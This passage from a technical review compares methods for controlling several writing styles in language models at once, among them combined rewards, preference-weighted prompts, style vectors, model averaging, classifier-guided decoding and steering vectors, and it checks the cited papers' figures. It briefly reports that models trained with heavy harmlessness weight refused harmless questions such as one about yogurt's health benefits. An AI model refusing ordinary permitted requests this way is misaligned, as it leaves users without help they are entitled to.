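Another table in the same paper gives 52.0 instead of 46.0 for the trained model on positive and informal text. The comparison with GPT-4 also favours the trained models, because the same classifiers supplied their rewards and scored the test. When GPT-4 was asked only for informal text, the formality classifier judged its output informal just 38.9% of the time. De Langis and colleagues attribute this partly to different definitions of informality.

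Combinations that are common in human writing had higher success rates after training. The researchers suggest that rare combinations were held back by a standard part of the reward, a penalty for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities. The penalty is meant to keep the text fluent, but it also discourages kinds of text that the original model rarely wrote. Much of the difference in success rates existed before training, however, and the improvements were less uneven than the final rates. Negative and formal text, the rarest combination, gained 30.5 percentage points, second only to the 35.3 points for positive and formal text.

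De Langis and colleagues then trained four models on three styles each. Each arrow points from the two-style model's rate to the three-style model's rate, both in percent.

| Added style | Sentiment | Formality | Added style's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, with positive and formal | 85.5 → 85.5 | 75.9 → 77.8 | 57.1 → 66.6 |
| Neutral emotion, with positive and formal | 85.5 → 68.7 | 75.9 → 56.2 | 28.0 → 46.7 |
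| Toxicity, with negative and informal | 65.9 → 57.8 | 76.7 → 67.9 | 6.8 → 18.7 |
| Neutral emotion, with negative and informal | 65.9 → 55.6 | 76.7 → 73.7 | 44.4 → 52.7 |

The table above corrects the original, which swaps the two starting values in the second row. In three of the four cases, adding a style weakened control of the other two. Neutral emotion conflicts with positive sentiment almost by definition, so weaker control is unsurprising in that case. Adding irony did not weaken control of the other styles, but the classifier had already labelled 57% of texts as ironic when the model had not been trained for irony. Either positive, formal continuations are ironic surprisingly often or the classifier labels too many texts as ironic.

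The paper doesn't report how often a text had all three styles, but the separate rates imply a share between 29.8% and 66.6% for the irony model and at most 18.7% for the toxicity model.

### Rewarding closeness to a target

Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control amounts. Their reward for a rewrite was the negative of its squared steering error. This is also a sum of separate parts, because miscalibration $m$ and orthogonality $o$ come from perpendicular components of the miss:

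$$\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert^2 = \big(m\,\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert\big)^2 + \big(o\,\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert\big)^2.$$

Nobody has to choose the weights, since they follow from how far the user asked the text to move and how far it actually moved. If the model can hit the target exactly, both parts reach zero together and there is no trade-off. The justification given for this reward assumes that every target is reachable and that the dimensions are independent.

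They trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 3,072 requests to change either reading difficulty or formality without changing the other. The training gave extra weight to source texts with unusual combinations of difficulty and formality. The test used 1,024 requests of the same kind on 64 new source texts. The table shows average scores, and lower is better.

| Model or reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
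|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 untrained attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error reduced it from 0.300 to 0.119. But a rough calculation from the rules for generating targets suggests that returning every text unchanged would give an error of about 0.35, so the untrained model was only slightly better than doing nothing.

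Each partial reward made the measure it left out worse. Rewarding low orthogonality alone also left the steering error higher than before training. Chang and colleagues suspect that partial rewards give the model too little guidance. For example, if the reward counts only miscalibration in reading difficulty, every level of formality gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't stop the model from drifting to a bad one.

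Almost all of the improvement from the full reward came from lower miscalibration. Average orthogonality worsened slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its table lists that figure for the best of 128 attempts.) Word-for-word copies, which made up 13.2% of the untrained model's answers, lowered its average because they have no side effects. If every copy scored zero, the untrained model's average on the texts it changed was 0.147 / 0.868, or about 0.169. The trained model never copied, so by this estimate its side effects were slightly smaller relative to how far it moved the text.

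Orthogonality does not depend on how far a model moves its texts, so a model that moves them further can still change the other dimension more. The trained model edited more heavily. The BLEU score between source and rewrite, which measures word overlap and is 1 for identical texts, fell from 0.864 to 0.529.

The researchers also tested requests to change reading difficulty and formality together, which the training had not included. "Correlated" requests move the two in the same direction, and "anti-correlated" requests move them in opposite directions. The table shows average orthogonality.

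| Requests | Untrained | Best of 128 | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Anti-correlated | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a sign that the model learned to control the two dimensions more independently. That may be right, but the gap shrank because the model got worse at correlated requests and barely improved at anti-correlated ones. A model that tends to make text harder and more formal together gets some correlated requests partly right by accident, and it loses that advantage if training removes the tendency. The result is therefore some evidence of less entanglement, but it doesn't show that the model became more accurate on joint requests overall.

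The experiment covers one small model and two dimensions. Its reward did not measure length or variety of vocabulary, so training did not push the model to preserve them.

### One model for many trade-offs

Training with a fixed weighting of the rewards produces a model with one trade-off, so offering eleven trade-offs takes eleven training runs and eleven stored models. One way to reduce the training and storage is to average the parameters of a few separately trained models. Another is to put the user's preference weights in the prompt and train a single model to respond to them.

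*One Model for All*, from April 2026, takes the second approach with a method called Multi-Objective Control, or MOC. The main experiments use Llama 2 7B, first fine-tuned on good answers. Each round of reinforcement learning then works as follows:

1. A program draws a batch of prompts and gives each one a set of preference weights, chosen from eleven that run from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.
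2. It writes the weights at the start of the prompt.
3. The model responds, and a separate reward model scores the response on each objective.
4. The program calculates the weighted sum of the rewards and a penalty for rewards whose pattern differs too much from the weights.
5. It balances the two by looking for an update that improves both, and then updates the model.

With $p$ for the weights, $J$ for the training objectives built from the rewards and $R$ for the rewards themselves, the model maximises

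$$c_1\,p^{\top}J - c_2\,\max\!\big(\mathrm{MSE}(R,p)-\phi,\,0\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference, $\phi$ is a tolerance of 0.1, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the balance from step 5. Finding that balance exactly would require a costly gradient calculation for every objective. The researchers derive an approximation that needs only quantities already available during training, so the method costs about as much as training on one reward.

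The penalty makes the preference weights act somewhat like targets. Before comparing rewards with weights, the program rescales each reward so that 1 is its running average and 0 is two standard deviations below it. A weight of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a reward about one standard deviation below average. The method thus combines maximising rewards with matching stated values, and it can aim for outcomes that maximising a weighted sum would miss.

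A toy problem in the paper illustrates the difference. A simulated fisherman has 200 steps, and on each one he can fish or gather wood, with a 50% chance of success either way. He ends up with about 100 items however he divides his time, so the Pareto front is a straight line. If wood gets a weight of 0.6, the weighted sum is highest when he gathers only wood. Agents trained on the weighted sum tended to let one objective dominate, while a single agent trained with MOC stayed close to the requested proportions.

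For language models, the researchers measured each method's *hypervolume*. This is the area, starting from a fixed point with poor scores, that covers all outcomes that at least one of the method's outcomes matches or beats on every score. A larger area means a better and wider range of trade-offs.

| Method | Models trained | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
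| MOC | 1 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context, which puts target rewards in the prompt | 1 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| A separate model for each set of weights | 5 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Averaging separately trained models | 2 | 6.10 | 8.91 |

MOC's lead is large for humour and modest for harmlessness. The separate models were at a disadvantage because there were only five of them, and five points cover less area than eleven even along the same front. A second test checked whether the balance of rewards followed the order of the weights, and both MOC and the separate models had a perfect rank correlation of 1.00 for both pairs.

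Control was weaker with three objectives. When the prompt set weights for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, the rank correlations between weight and reward were 0.83, 0.51 and 0.65. The average correlation for Rewards-in-Context was only 0.33. The three-objective test ranks each reward separately, so its results aren't directly comparable with the perfect scores for pairs of objectives.

In the paper's own tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the full method had a rank correlation of 0.96 for harmlessness and helpfulness. Removing the penalty, which left weights in the prompt and an ordinary weighted sum, lowered the correlation to 0.56.

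### Choosing which weights to train on

Lee and colleagues published the most recent work on this problem in October 2026. Their method, MAESTRO, also writes the preference weights into the prompt of a Llama 2 7B model, but it trains on the plain weighted sum of the rewards. They study which weights to use in training. In their tests, training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it made the model behave almost the same way at every setting, and training mostly on extreme weights worked better.

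Training for the best average can also sacrifice uncommon requests. If a change improves the score by 0.1 for 90% of the weights and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.08. MAESTRO counters this with an adversary, a second part of the program that searches for weights the model serves badly. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $r$ for the list of rewards, the objective is

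$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[w^{\top}r\big].$$

$\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that add up to one. The values in $\alpha$ determine whether it favours balanced weights, extreme ones or one particular objective. Training starts with all weights equally likely and repeats two steps:

1. **Update the adversary.** The model answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. The program scores each answer relative to the others in the batch, so that a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate, and shifts $\alpha$ toward the weights with low scores.
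2. **Update the model.** The model answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and learns from the weighted sum of the original rewards.

The adversary chooses a distribution because a single worst set of weights could jump abruptly from one update to the next.

The table shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. The third column gives each method's lowest weighted reward across the tested settings. Bone Soups and Rewarded Soups average separately trained models, and Panacea builds the preference weights into a model's adapter.

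| Method | Hypervolume | Worst weighted reward | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.12 |

Training eleven separate models took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 each, so MAESTRO covered the whole range in roughly the GPU time needed for one. It also led on humour and helpfulness. On summaries, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the source, its hypervolume (1.478) was practically the same as that of Bone Soups (1.470), and its worst weighted reward was lower. Lee and colleagues did not test MOC. The hypervolumes in the two papers use different reference points, so they don't show which method is better.

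The adversary chooses weights that produce low rewards, but a low reward does not always mean the model is poorly trained. In the three-outcome example, a perfect model scores 0.9 at either extreme but only 0.5 with equal weights. The adversary would keep choosing equal weights, even though the model could not improve there. Lee and colleagues report that weighted rewards were indeed lowest near the middle. Still, none of the three fixed distributions they tried in place of the adversary did better than MAESTRO on either pair of objectives. MAESTRO's advantage was modest for harmlessness and large for humour.

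Changing the training weights cannot create a trade-off between objectives that hardly conflict. Reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked two answers the same way about 26% of the time, so improving one usually worsens the other. Reward models for summary quality and faithfulness agreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scores. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries at every setting.

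### What the weights control

Most of the objectives in these two papers are broad qualities. Helpfulness, harmlessness, faithfulness and summary quality all depend on a text's content as well as its style. Humour is the closest to a feature of style. Neither paper tests requests for a particular length, level of formality or reading difficulty.

Shifting weight between humour and helpfulness probably also changes length. The instructions in MAESTRO's prompts describe humour as brief and casual, and Lee and colleagues note that the humour reward model favours short replies over long explanations, whereas helpfulness calls for thorough, detailed answers. Learned rewards also often have a length bias of their own.

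Training with a reward model can also produce the wrong behaviour. On another set of questions, models trained with every method refused to discuss harmless subjects, such as the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had a high weight. The reward model used in training rewarded those refusals, while a different one penalised them.

Behaviour can also change unevenly as the weights change. Lee and colleagues show three of MAESTRO's answers to a question about which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. The equal-weight answer is much closer to the first answer than to the refusal, so a user who wanted a particular degree of caution would have to find the right weights by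 trial and error.

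## Combining separately trained adapters, models and classifiers

A model trained to follow preference weights handles only the objectives it was trained on, so adding another style dimension means training it again. An alternative is to train a separate adapter, model or classifier for each dimension and combine them when generating text. Five dimensions with three levels each give 243 combinations, but a developer has to train only a handful of these components. This approach reduces training only if the separately trained components work together.

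### Adding style changes to a model's weights

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, combine styles by doing arithmetic on weights. They controlled length, vocabulary difficulty, sentence complexity, sentiment and politeness. For length, the method has four steps:

1. **Write opposite answers.** GPT-4o-mini answers 7,000 everyday instructions twice, once concisely and once at length.
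2. **Train two models.** One copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, learns from the concise answers and another copy from the long ones.
3. **Subtract.** The difference between the two models' weights, $\sigma$, is the *style vector* for length.
4. **Scale and add.** A program multiplies the style vector by a chosen strength $\lambda$ and adds it to the weights of the model that the user wants to control.

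For the other four dimensions, GPT-4o-mini was prompted to keep the content and word count the same, so that little except the style would differ. A style vector has one entry for every weight in the model, while an adapter can store a similar change in far fewer numbers. A style vector changes the model's weights before generation starts, whereas a steering vector changes its activations during generation.

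To control two dimensions, the program adds both vectors to the original weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda_1\sigma_1 + \lambda_2\sigma_2$$

Wang and colleagues applied the vectors to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the version of the model trained as an assistant. They tested all ten pairs of dimensions but never three at once. If two controls don't interfere, their effects add up, and a graph of any measured feature against $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ is a flat plane. They report such planes, which would make spillover predictable and therefore correctable. Their evidence is a set of plots, and they give no number for how closely the points fit a plane.

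The spillover can be large. The table shows the changes in the measured features from one trained model to its opposite, calculated from the published averages on test instructions. Sentence complexity is the average distance between grammatically linked words. Higher sentiment scores mean more negative text, and higher politeness scores mean ruder text.

| Change in style | Tokens | Syllables per word | Sentence complexity | Sentiment | Politeness |
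|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise to verbose | +163.4 | −0.01 | +0.37 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Easy to hard words | +1.2 | +0.51 | +0.23 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| Simple to complex sentences | +11.2 | +0.14 | +1.91 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Positive to negative | +3.3 | −0.08 | 0.00 | +1.26 | +0.02 |
| Polite to rude | −0.4 | −0.25 | +0.06 | +0.65 | +0.22 |

The change from polite to rude moved sentiment about half as far as the sentiment control did, and it made words shorter. GPT-4o-mini's training answers already had nearly the same differences, so this entanglement came from the data, not from adding the weights.

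If the effects do add up, a user can cancel some of the spillover. Based on the table, a user could make a text ruder without shortening its words by also adding the vocabulary vector at a strength of about 0.49 (0.25 / 0.51). That correction would raise sentence complexity by about 0.11, so holding every other feature steady requires solving for all five strengths together.

However, a given strength does not produce a fixed amount of change. Raising $\lambda$ for length by 1 added about 199 tokens to the assistant's answers to everyday instructions but only 61 to its solutions to school mathematics problems. The sentiment vector had only about a third of its original effect on the assistant. To get a specific amount of change, a user would have to calibrate each vector for the model and the task.

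Wang and colleagues also report that prompting was far less precise than style vectors for most dimensions. That comparison is doubtful for length, because the printed prompt for length is a copy of the one for sentence complexity and does not mention length.

### Averaging models trained on different rewards

Rewarded Soups (Ramé and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Developers make several copies of one model, train each on a different reward, and average the copies' weights in the proportions the user prefers. According to Wang and colleagues, the weights stay linearly related when the copies start from the same model. In the tests described earlier, these averages covered almost as good a range of trade-offs as five separately trained models, but did much worse than MAESTRO on some preferences.

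Averaging the weights of two working networks doesn't always give a working one. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ returns the input unchanged when $a = b = 1$, and also when $a = b = -1$. The average of these two networks has $a = b = 0$ and returns zero for every input. Training both networks from the same starting weights makes this problem less likely, because they keep most of their weights in common, but it could return if training moves them far apart.

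Averaging also dilutes each style. If copy $i$ differs from the starting model $\theta_0$ by a change $\delta_i$, and the preference weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the average is

$$\sum_i w_i(\theta_0 + \delta_i) = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\delta_i.$$

When the weights must add up to 1, combining two models equally gives each change half its strength, and combining five gives each a fifth. This may suit a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but not a user who wants a text to be both as formal as the formal model's and as short as the concise model's. Style vectors avoid the dilution because their strengths don't have to add up to 1, but large strengths produce a model further from any the developers have trained.

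Both kinds of weight arithmetic require models with the same architecture, since each weight needs a counterpart. Combining the models' next-word probabilities requires only a shared vocabulary.

### Reweighting the next word

A classifier can also guide a language model without changing its weights. Let $x$ be the text so far and $P(v\mid x)$ the model's probability for a candidate next word $v$. (Real systems work with tokens.) Suppose the user wants a formal text, and write $a$ for that attribute. A classifier estimates $P(a\mid x,v)$, the probability that the finished text will be formal if it continues with $v$. Bayes' rule then gives

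$$P(v\mid x,a) = \frac{P(v\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,v)}{P(a\mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate. The program can therefore multiply each word's probability by the classifier's estimate and rescale the results so they add up to 1. For two attributes that are independent once $x$ and $v$ are known, the two estimates multiply:

$$P(v\mid x,a_1,a_2) \propto P(v\mid x)\,P(a_1\mid x,v)\,P(a_2\mid x,v)$$

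In this example, a model chooses among three candidate words to continue "The club decided to", and the text should be both formal and easy to read. The figures are invented.

| Word | Language model | Formal | Easy to read | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scrap | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 33% |
| cancel | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.126 | 52% |
| discontinue | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 15% |

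With the formality classifier alone, "cancel" and "discontinue" would tie at 39%. Adding the second classifier puts "cancel" ahead, because it is the only word that scores reasonably well on both. To give formality more influence, the program can raise the formality classifier's estimates to a power greater than one before multiplying. Squaring them lifts "cancel" to 61% and "discontinue" to 26%.

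The formula has two weaknesses for style control. It counts the same evidence twice when the classifiers overlap, as they would if formality and advanced vocabulary both depended on long words. It also makes the text more likely to be classified as formal without targeting a particular degree of formality.

Before choosing each word, PPLM (2019) slightly changes the model's activations to raise a classifier's score. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein published in 2021, instead adjusts the word probabilities, using a classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have the desired feature.

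PPLM and FUDGE have both struggled when more attributes are requested. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) quote benchmark results for restaurant reviews with a requested sentiment, cuisine, tense and gender of the writer. Guessing would get 42.5% of these attributes right on average. PPLM and FUDGE, both built on GPT-2 Medium, got 42.5% and 41.7% right, while most methods that trained the generator got between 64% and 69%. PPLM did better in Lorandi and Belz's rerun, which requested only sentiment and topic.

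### C3TG and its repair loop

*C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to 17 attributes: six emotions, five styles such as humour and sarcasm, two tones and four topics. The system writes a draft and then corrects it.

The drafting step combines language models instead of classifiers. The researchers train a separate adapter for Llama 2 7B on text with each kind of attribute. At every step, the program looks for a distribution $P$ that stays close to the distributions $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ of the attribute models. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, and minimises

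$$\sum_i \lambda_i \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q_i(v)},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the importance of attribute $i$. Setting the derivative for each word to zero, while keeping the probabilities' total at 1, gives

$$P(v) \propto \prod_i Q_i(v)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i.$$

This is a weighted geometric mean, and it favours words that are fairly likely under every model. Suppose a joyful model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a professional model gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The middle word ranks last under an ordinary average, at 0.30 against 0.35 for the others, but first under the geometric mean, at 0.38 against 0.31.

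Wang and colleagues found that combining models' word probabilities gave weaker control than style vectors, especially beyond the range of the training styles. But they used ordinary weighted sums, which can produce negative probabilities outside that range, so their result doesn't rule out geometric means.

The drafting formula cannot set how strongly the text expresses an attribute, because it depends only on the ratios between the importance scores. A request for "joy 0.9, polite 0.8" gives the same distribution as one for "joy 0.09, polite 0.08". With a single attribute, the score has no effect.

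Any control over amounts must therefore come from the repair loop. A small classifier for each attribute scores the draft between 0 and 1, and the program calculates an "energy", which is lower for better texts:

$$E(y) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\lvert C_i(y)-T_i\rvert + \sum_j \beta_j\,\lvert C_j(y)-C_j(y_{\text{prev}})\rvert$$

Here $y$ is the new version, $y_{\text{prev}}$ the previous one, $C_i$ a classifier's score and $T_i$ the requested value. The first sum penalises missing the requested values. The second penalises changes in attributes that the current rewrite was meant to keep, and the penalty $\beta_j$ is larger for attributes that usually change together with the one being corrected. For instance, fear and joy tend to move in opposite directions, so when a rewrite adds joy, the penalty for changing fear is larger.

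A Llama 2 model turns these numbers into instructions such as "raise humour slightly and keep the theme of courage". It first addresses the largest misses, then balances the remaining attributes, and finally makes small adjustments to all of them. The program keeps a rewrite only if it lowers the energy, and finding one that does takes about four attempts per round.

Li and colleagues tested the loop on short stories with two difficult requests. One was for fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0, which conflict, and the other was for romance and love at 0.7 each, which overlap. The table shows how far the stories were from the targets on average, and the drift, the average change in attributes that should have stayed the same. Model Arithmetic is an earlier method that combines the outputs of several models.

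| Method | Miss, fear and joy | Drift, fear and joy | Miss, romance and love | Drift, romance and love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Arithmetic | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| One rewriting prompt | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| C3TG | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

C3TG clearly did best, but the comparison was uneven. C3TG had about a dozen attempts (three rounds of four), with classifiers helping to choose among them, while the prompting baseline had only one. The printed prompts for that baseline also omit one of the listed targets, politeness at 0.5. A fairer test would let the baseline make a dozen attempts and keep the best.

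In the main tests, C3TG matched 90.4% of the requested attributes in short stories, compared with 89.4% for a single prompt. For longer stories, the figures were 85.6% and 80.0%. These scores came from classifiers that the paper describes only as pre-trained, so they may be the same ones that guided the repairs. Human raters gave C3TG 4.74 out of 5 and the prompt 4.73 for how well the short stories matched the requested attributes.

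The repair loop adds about 25 percentage points to C3TG's accuracy on short stories. The drafting step alone scored 65.2%, one round of repair raised this to 74.2%, and two rounds to 85.6%. Removing the penalty for disturbing other attributes lowered the full system's score to 78.5%.

The energy has no term for preserving the source's facts. In one published example, C3TG had to make a story joyful, humorous, casual and informative. In the original, a man who says he is disabled washes a blanket after his cat vomits on it. The final scores all came within 0.04 of their targets, but the rewritten story omits the disability and adds a claim about how fast cats recover from nausea. The recovery time changed from twenty minutes to half an hour and back in successive rewrites. The final energy was 0.97, although the loop is supposed to continue until the energy reaches 0.025 or it runs out of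 rounds.

### Inverting a classifier

C3TG uses classifiers to judge finished drafts, whereas *classifier inversion* uses them to produce the control signal by searching for an input that gets the desired labels. Bing and Shao tested classifier inversion in August 2026 and found that it can fail completely even when the classifiers indicate success.

The encoder in their system turns a review into a code, with 32 numbers for each attribute. For each attribute, a classifier predicts the label from those 32 numbers, and a language model learns to write the review from the whole code. During training, the code always comes from a real review. A user has only the wanted attributes, so the system needs another way to get a code. In the inversion test, a program started from an artificial code and adjusted it in 50 steps to make the classifiers as confident as possible in the wanted labels.

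The search scored well on its classifiers, but the resulting text showed little sign of the requested attributes. The table shows the average accuracy across sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense, which separate classifiers measured when applied to the text. Guessing would score about 42.5%.

| Language model | Inverted code (%) | Proposed remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 43.0 | 55.2 |
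| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | 46.9 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 41.5 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.3 | 64.2 |

One request for a negative review of a bar produced the words "class" and "kids" over and over. An LLM judge found no fluent reviews among 20 texts from inverted codes for the smallest model. Nine were repetitive or meaningless, and the other eleven were incoherent or drifted to subjects such as city news.

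The likely cause is that nothing keeps the search among codes that real reviews produce. For example, a classifier might compute its confidence from a single number $z$ as $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its confidence is 95% at $z = 3$ and 99.8% at $z = 6$, but never reaches 100%. A search for maximum confidence therefore keeps increasing $z$, even if every real review has a value between −2 and 2. Bing and Shao found that inverted codes were three to seven times as far from the training codes as codes that worked. In the LLaMA model, an inverted code disturbed the activations about 40 times as strongly as a code from a real review.

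They tested this explanation by adding a penalty for leaving the range of the training codes. Accuracy on combinations from the training data rose to 57.5% for the smaller GPT-2 and 52.9% for LLaMA, so distance from the training codes explains at least part of the failure.

Their remedy replaces the search with a small network that learns to predict the average code of the training reviews that share a set of labels. The language model then writes from that average. On the same combinations, this method scored 67.7% for GPT-2 and 81.7% for LLaMA. Averaging helps because each review's code also reflects details specific to that review, such as an unusual dish or turn of phrase. In GPT-2 Medium, codes for reviews with identical labels varied more (a standard deviation of 0.43) than the averages for different sets of labels (0.33).

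The remedy's scores in the table are for one combination missing from the training data, whereas inversion's are for combinations that were included. In a fairer test, with half the combinations missing from training, the remedy led by 7 to 19 percentage points on the three models compared. But its score of 61.5% on GPT-2 Medium was still below the best published method's 68.7%.

A test with sentiment alone, using LLaMA-3 8B, shows how much the result can depend on the classifier used to measure it. One classifier found the intended sentiment in 50.0% of the texts generated from inverted codes, which is chance level, and another found it in 91.6%. Bing and Shao attribute the high score to a classifier that labels garbled text as positive by default. But that classifier also labelled 83% of the texts meant to be negative as negative, which such a default can't explain. The garbled text probably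 still contained some positive or negative words. It was poor prose, with a perplexity of 432 compared with 17 for text generated from a real review's code.

The finding applies to systems in which a language model writes from such a code. Classifier-guided decoding is less prone to this failure because it starts from words that are already reasonably probable under the language model.

### What the combination costs

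In the tests by Elgaar and Amiri described earlier, OPT-350M took 2.5 seconds to generate 100 tokens without guidance. The table shows how much longer it took with each of six methods that guide the model during generation. The last column is calculated from the published times per token. Guided Decoding is an adaptation of FUDGE.

| Method | Slowdown | Time for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Decoding | 5 times | 11 seconds |
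| BOLT | 5 times | 11 seconds |
| PPLM | 61 times | 2.5 minutes |
| PiLM | 84 times | 3.5 minutes |
| COLD | 155 times | 6.4 minutes |
| Mix&Match | 237 times | 9.8 minutes |

The fastest method adjusts the word probabilities directly. PPLM is slower because it has to calculate changes to the activations for every token, and COLD and Mix&Match are slower because they revise a whole text many times. The relative differences in speed may be smaller for a large language model, because a classifier of fixed size would account for less of the total computation.

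The extra time often added little control. With one requested feature, BOLT had a squared error of 1.24, better than the score of about 2 for text unrelated to the request. Its error rose to 1.96 with five features and 2.59 with all 40, which is worse than unrelated text. Part of the problem may be the model used to guide these methods. They need a measure of how a small change would affect the score, which a counting rule can't provide, so Elgaar and Amiri trained a model to estimate the 40 features. Its squared error was only 0.16 on their test texts, but a method that searches for high scores can end up with texts on which the estimates are wrong.

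Li and colleagues report that C3TG is 1.6 times slower than their fastest baseline. They don't name that baseline, so the figure can't be compared with the slowdowns in the table.

Combining the outputs of whole models takes more computation with each added style. In Wang and colleagues' version, every style needs two trained models besides the one being controlled, so two styles require running five models for every token. Adding style vectors to the weights takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each style, after which the model runs at its normal speed. But each combination of settings needs its own merged copy of the model. A service whose users all choose different settings would have to store many copies or keep rebuilding them, whereas a program that works on word probabilities can change the settings with every request.

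## Adding several steering vectors to a model's activations

A program can switch steering vectors from one request to the next, so it does not need the separate model copies that changing the weights requires. Researchers can compute a steering vector from a few hundred examples without training anything. However, vectors that work well alone can cancel or mask one another's effects when added together.

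### Computing and adding one vector

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used a typical procedure:

1. **Write opposites.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes everyday questions, along with instructions that either call for a style or forbid it. The target model answers under both kinds of instruction.
2. **Filter.** A judge model discards answers that don't match their instruction.
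3. **Subtract.** A program averages the activations at one layer over the answers with the style, does the same for the answers without it, and subtracts the second average from the first.
4. **Add.** While the target model writes, the program multiplies this difference by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at that layer.

With $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ for the two averages and $\alpha$ for the strength, the vector $v$ and the new activation $h'$ are

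$$v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Each pair of answers also differs in wording and detail, but most of those differences cancel out in the averages. Consistent differences remain, so if a model's formal answers are usually longer than its informal ones, the formality vector will also partly encode length.

Subbiah and colleagues computed steering vectors for 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest to induce in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten hardest. Some vectors that worked on short questions, such as the one for second-person narration, did much worse on emails or summaries, but the one for tweet style did better on them.

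Steering vectors also have no common unit of strength. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found that a vector for power-seeking had its full effect between strengths of about −0.6 and 0.5. Beyond that range, the effect levelled off or reversed. They therefore look for the range in which each vector works steadily and rescale that range to run from −1 to 1.

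### How vectors interfere

The angle between two vectors determines how much they interfere when added. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be vectors of length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0 for vectors at right angles, positive for vectors that point in similar directions and negative for opposed ones. Adding both moves the activation along $u_1$ by

$$(u_1 + u_2)\cdot u_1 = 1 + c.$$

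Ghasemi and colleagues measured the cosines between steering vectors for five tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine between "concise" and "expert" was −0.45, so adding both vectors at equal length moves the activations only 0.55 times as far along each vector as adding that vector alone. For "casual" and "empathetic" the cosine was 0.46, so the activations move 1.46 times as far. If the strength of a tone in the text roughly follows the movement along its vector, "concise" and "expert" will come out too weak when combined, and "casual" and "empathetic" too strong.

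Someone who knows the angle can correct for it by dividing both strengths by $1 + c$. "Concise" and "expert" would then each need a strength of 1.82. But this increases the activation's total movement from 1.05 to 1.91 units, and large movements tend to make the text incoherent. The angles also change from layer to layer, so a correction that works at one layer may be wrong at another.

Unequal lengths make the problem worse. If two vectors have lengths $a$ and $b$ and the cosine between them is $c$, adding both moves the activations by $a + bc$ along the first. Among the personality trait vectors that Ghasemi and colleagues studied, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. With lengths of 1 and 2.8 and a cosine of −0.45, the movement along the shorter vector would be 1 − 1.26 = −0.26, and the text would show less of that trait than with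 no steering. Scaling all vectors to the same length prevents the longest from dominating, but someone still has to choose a strength for each.

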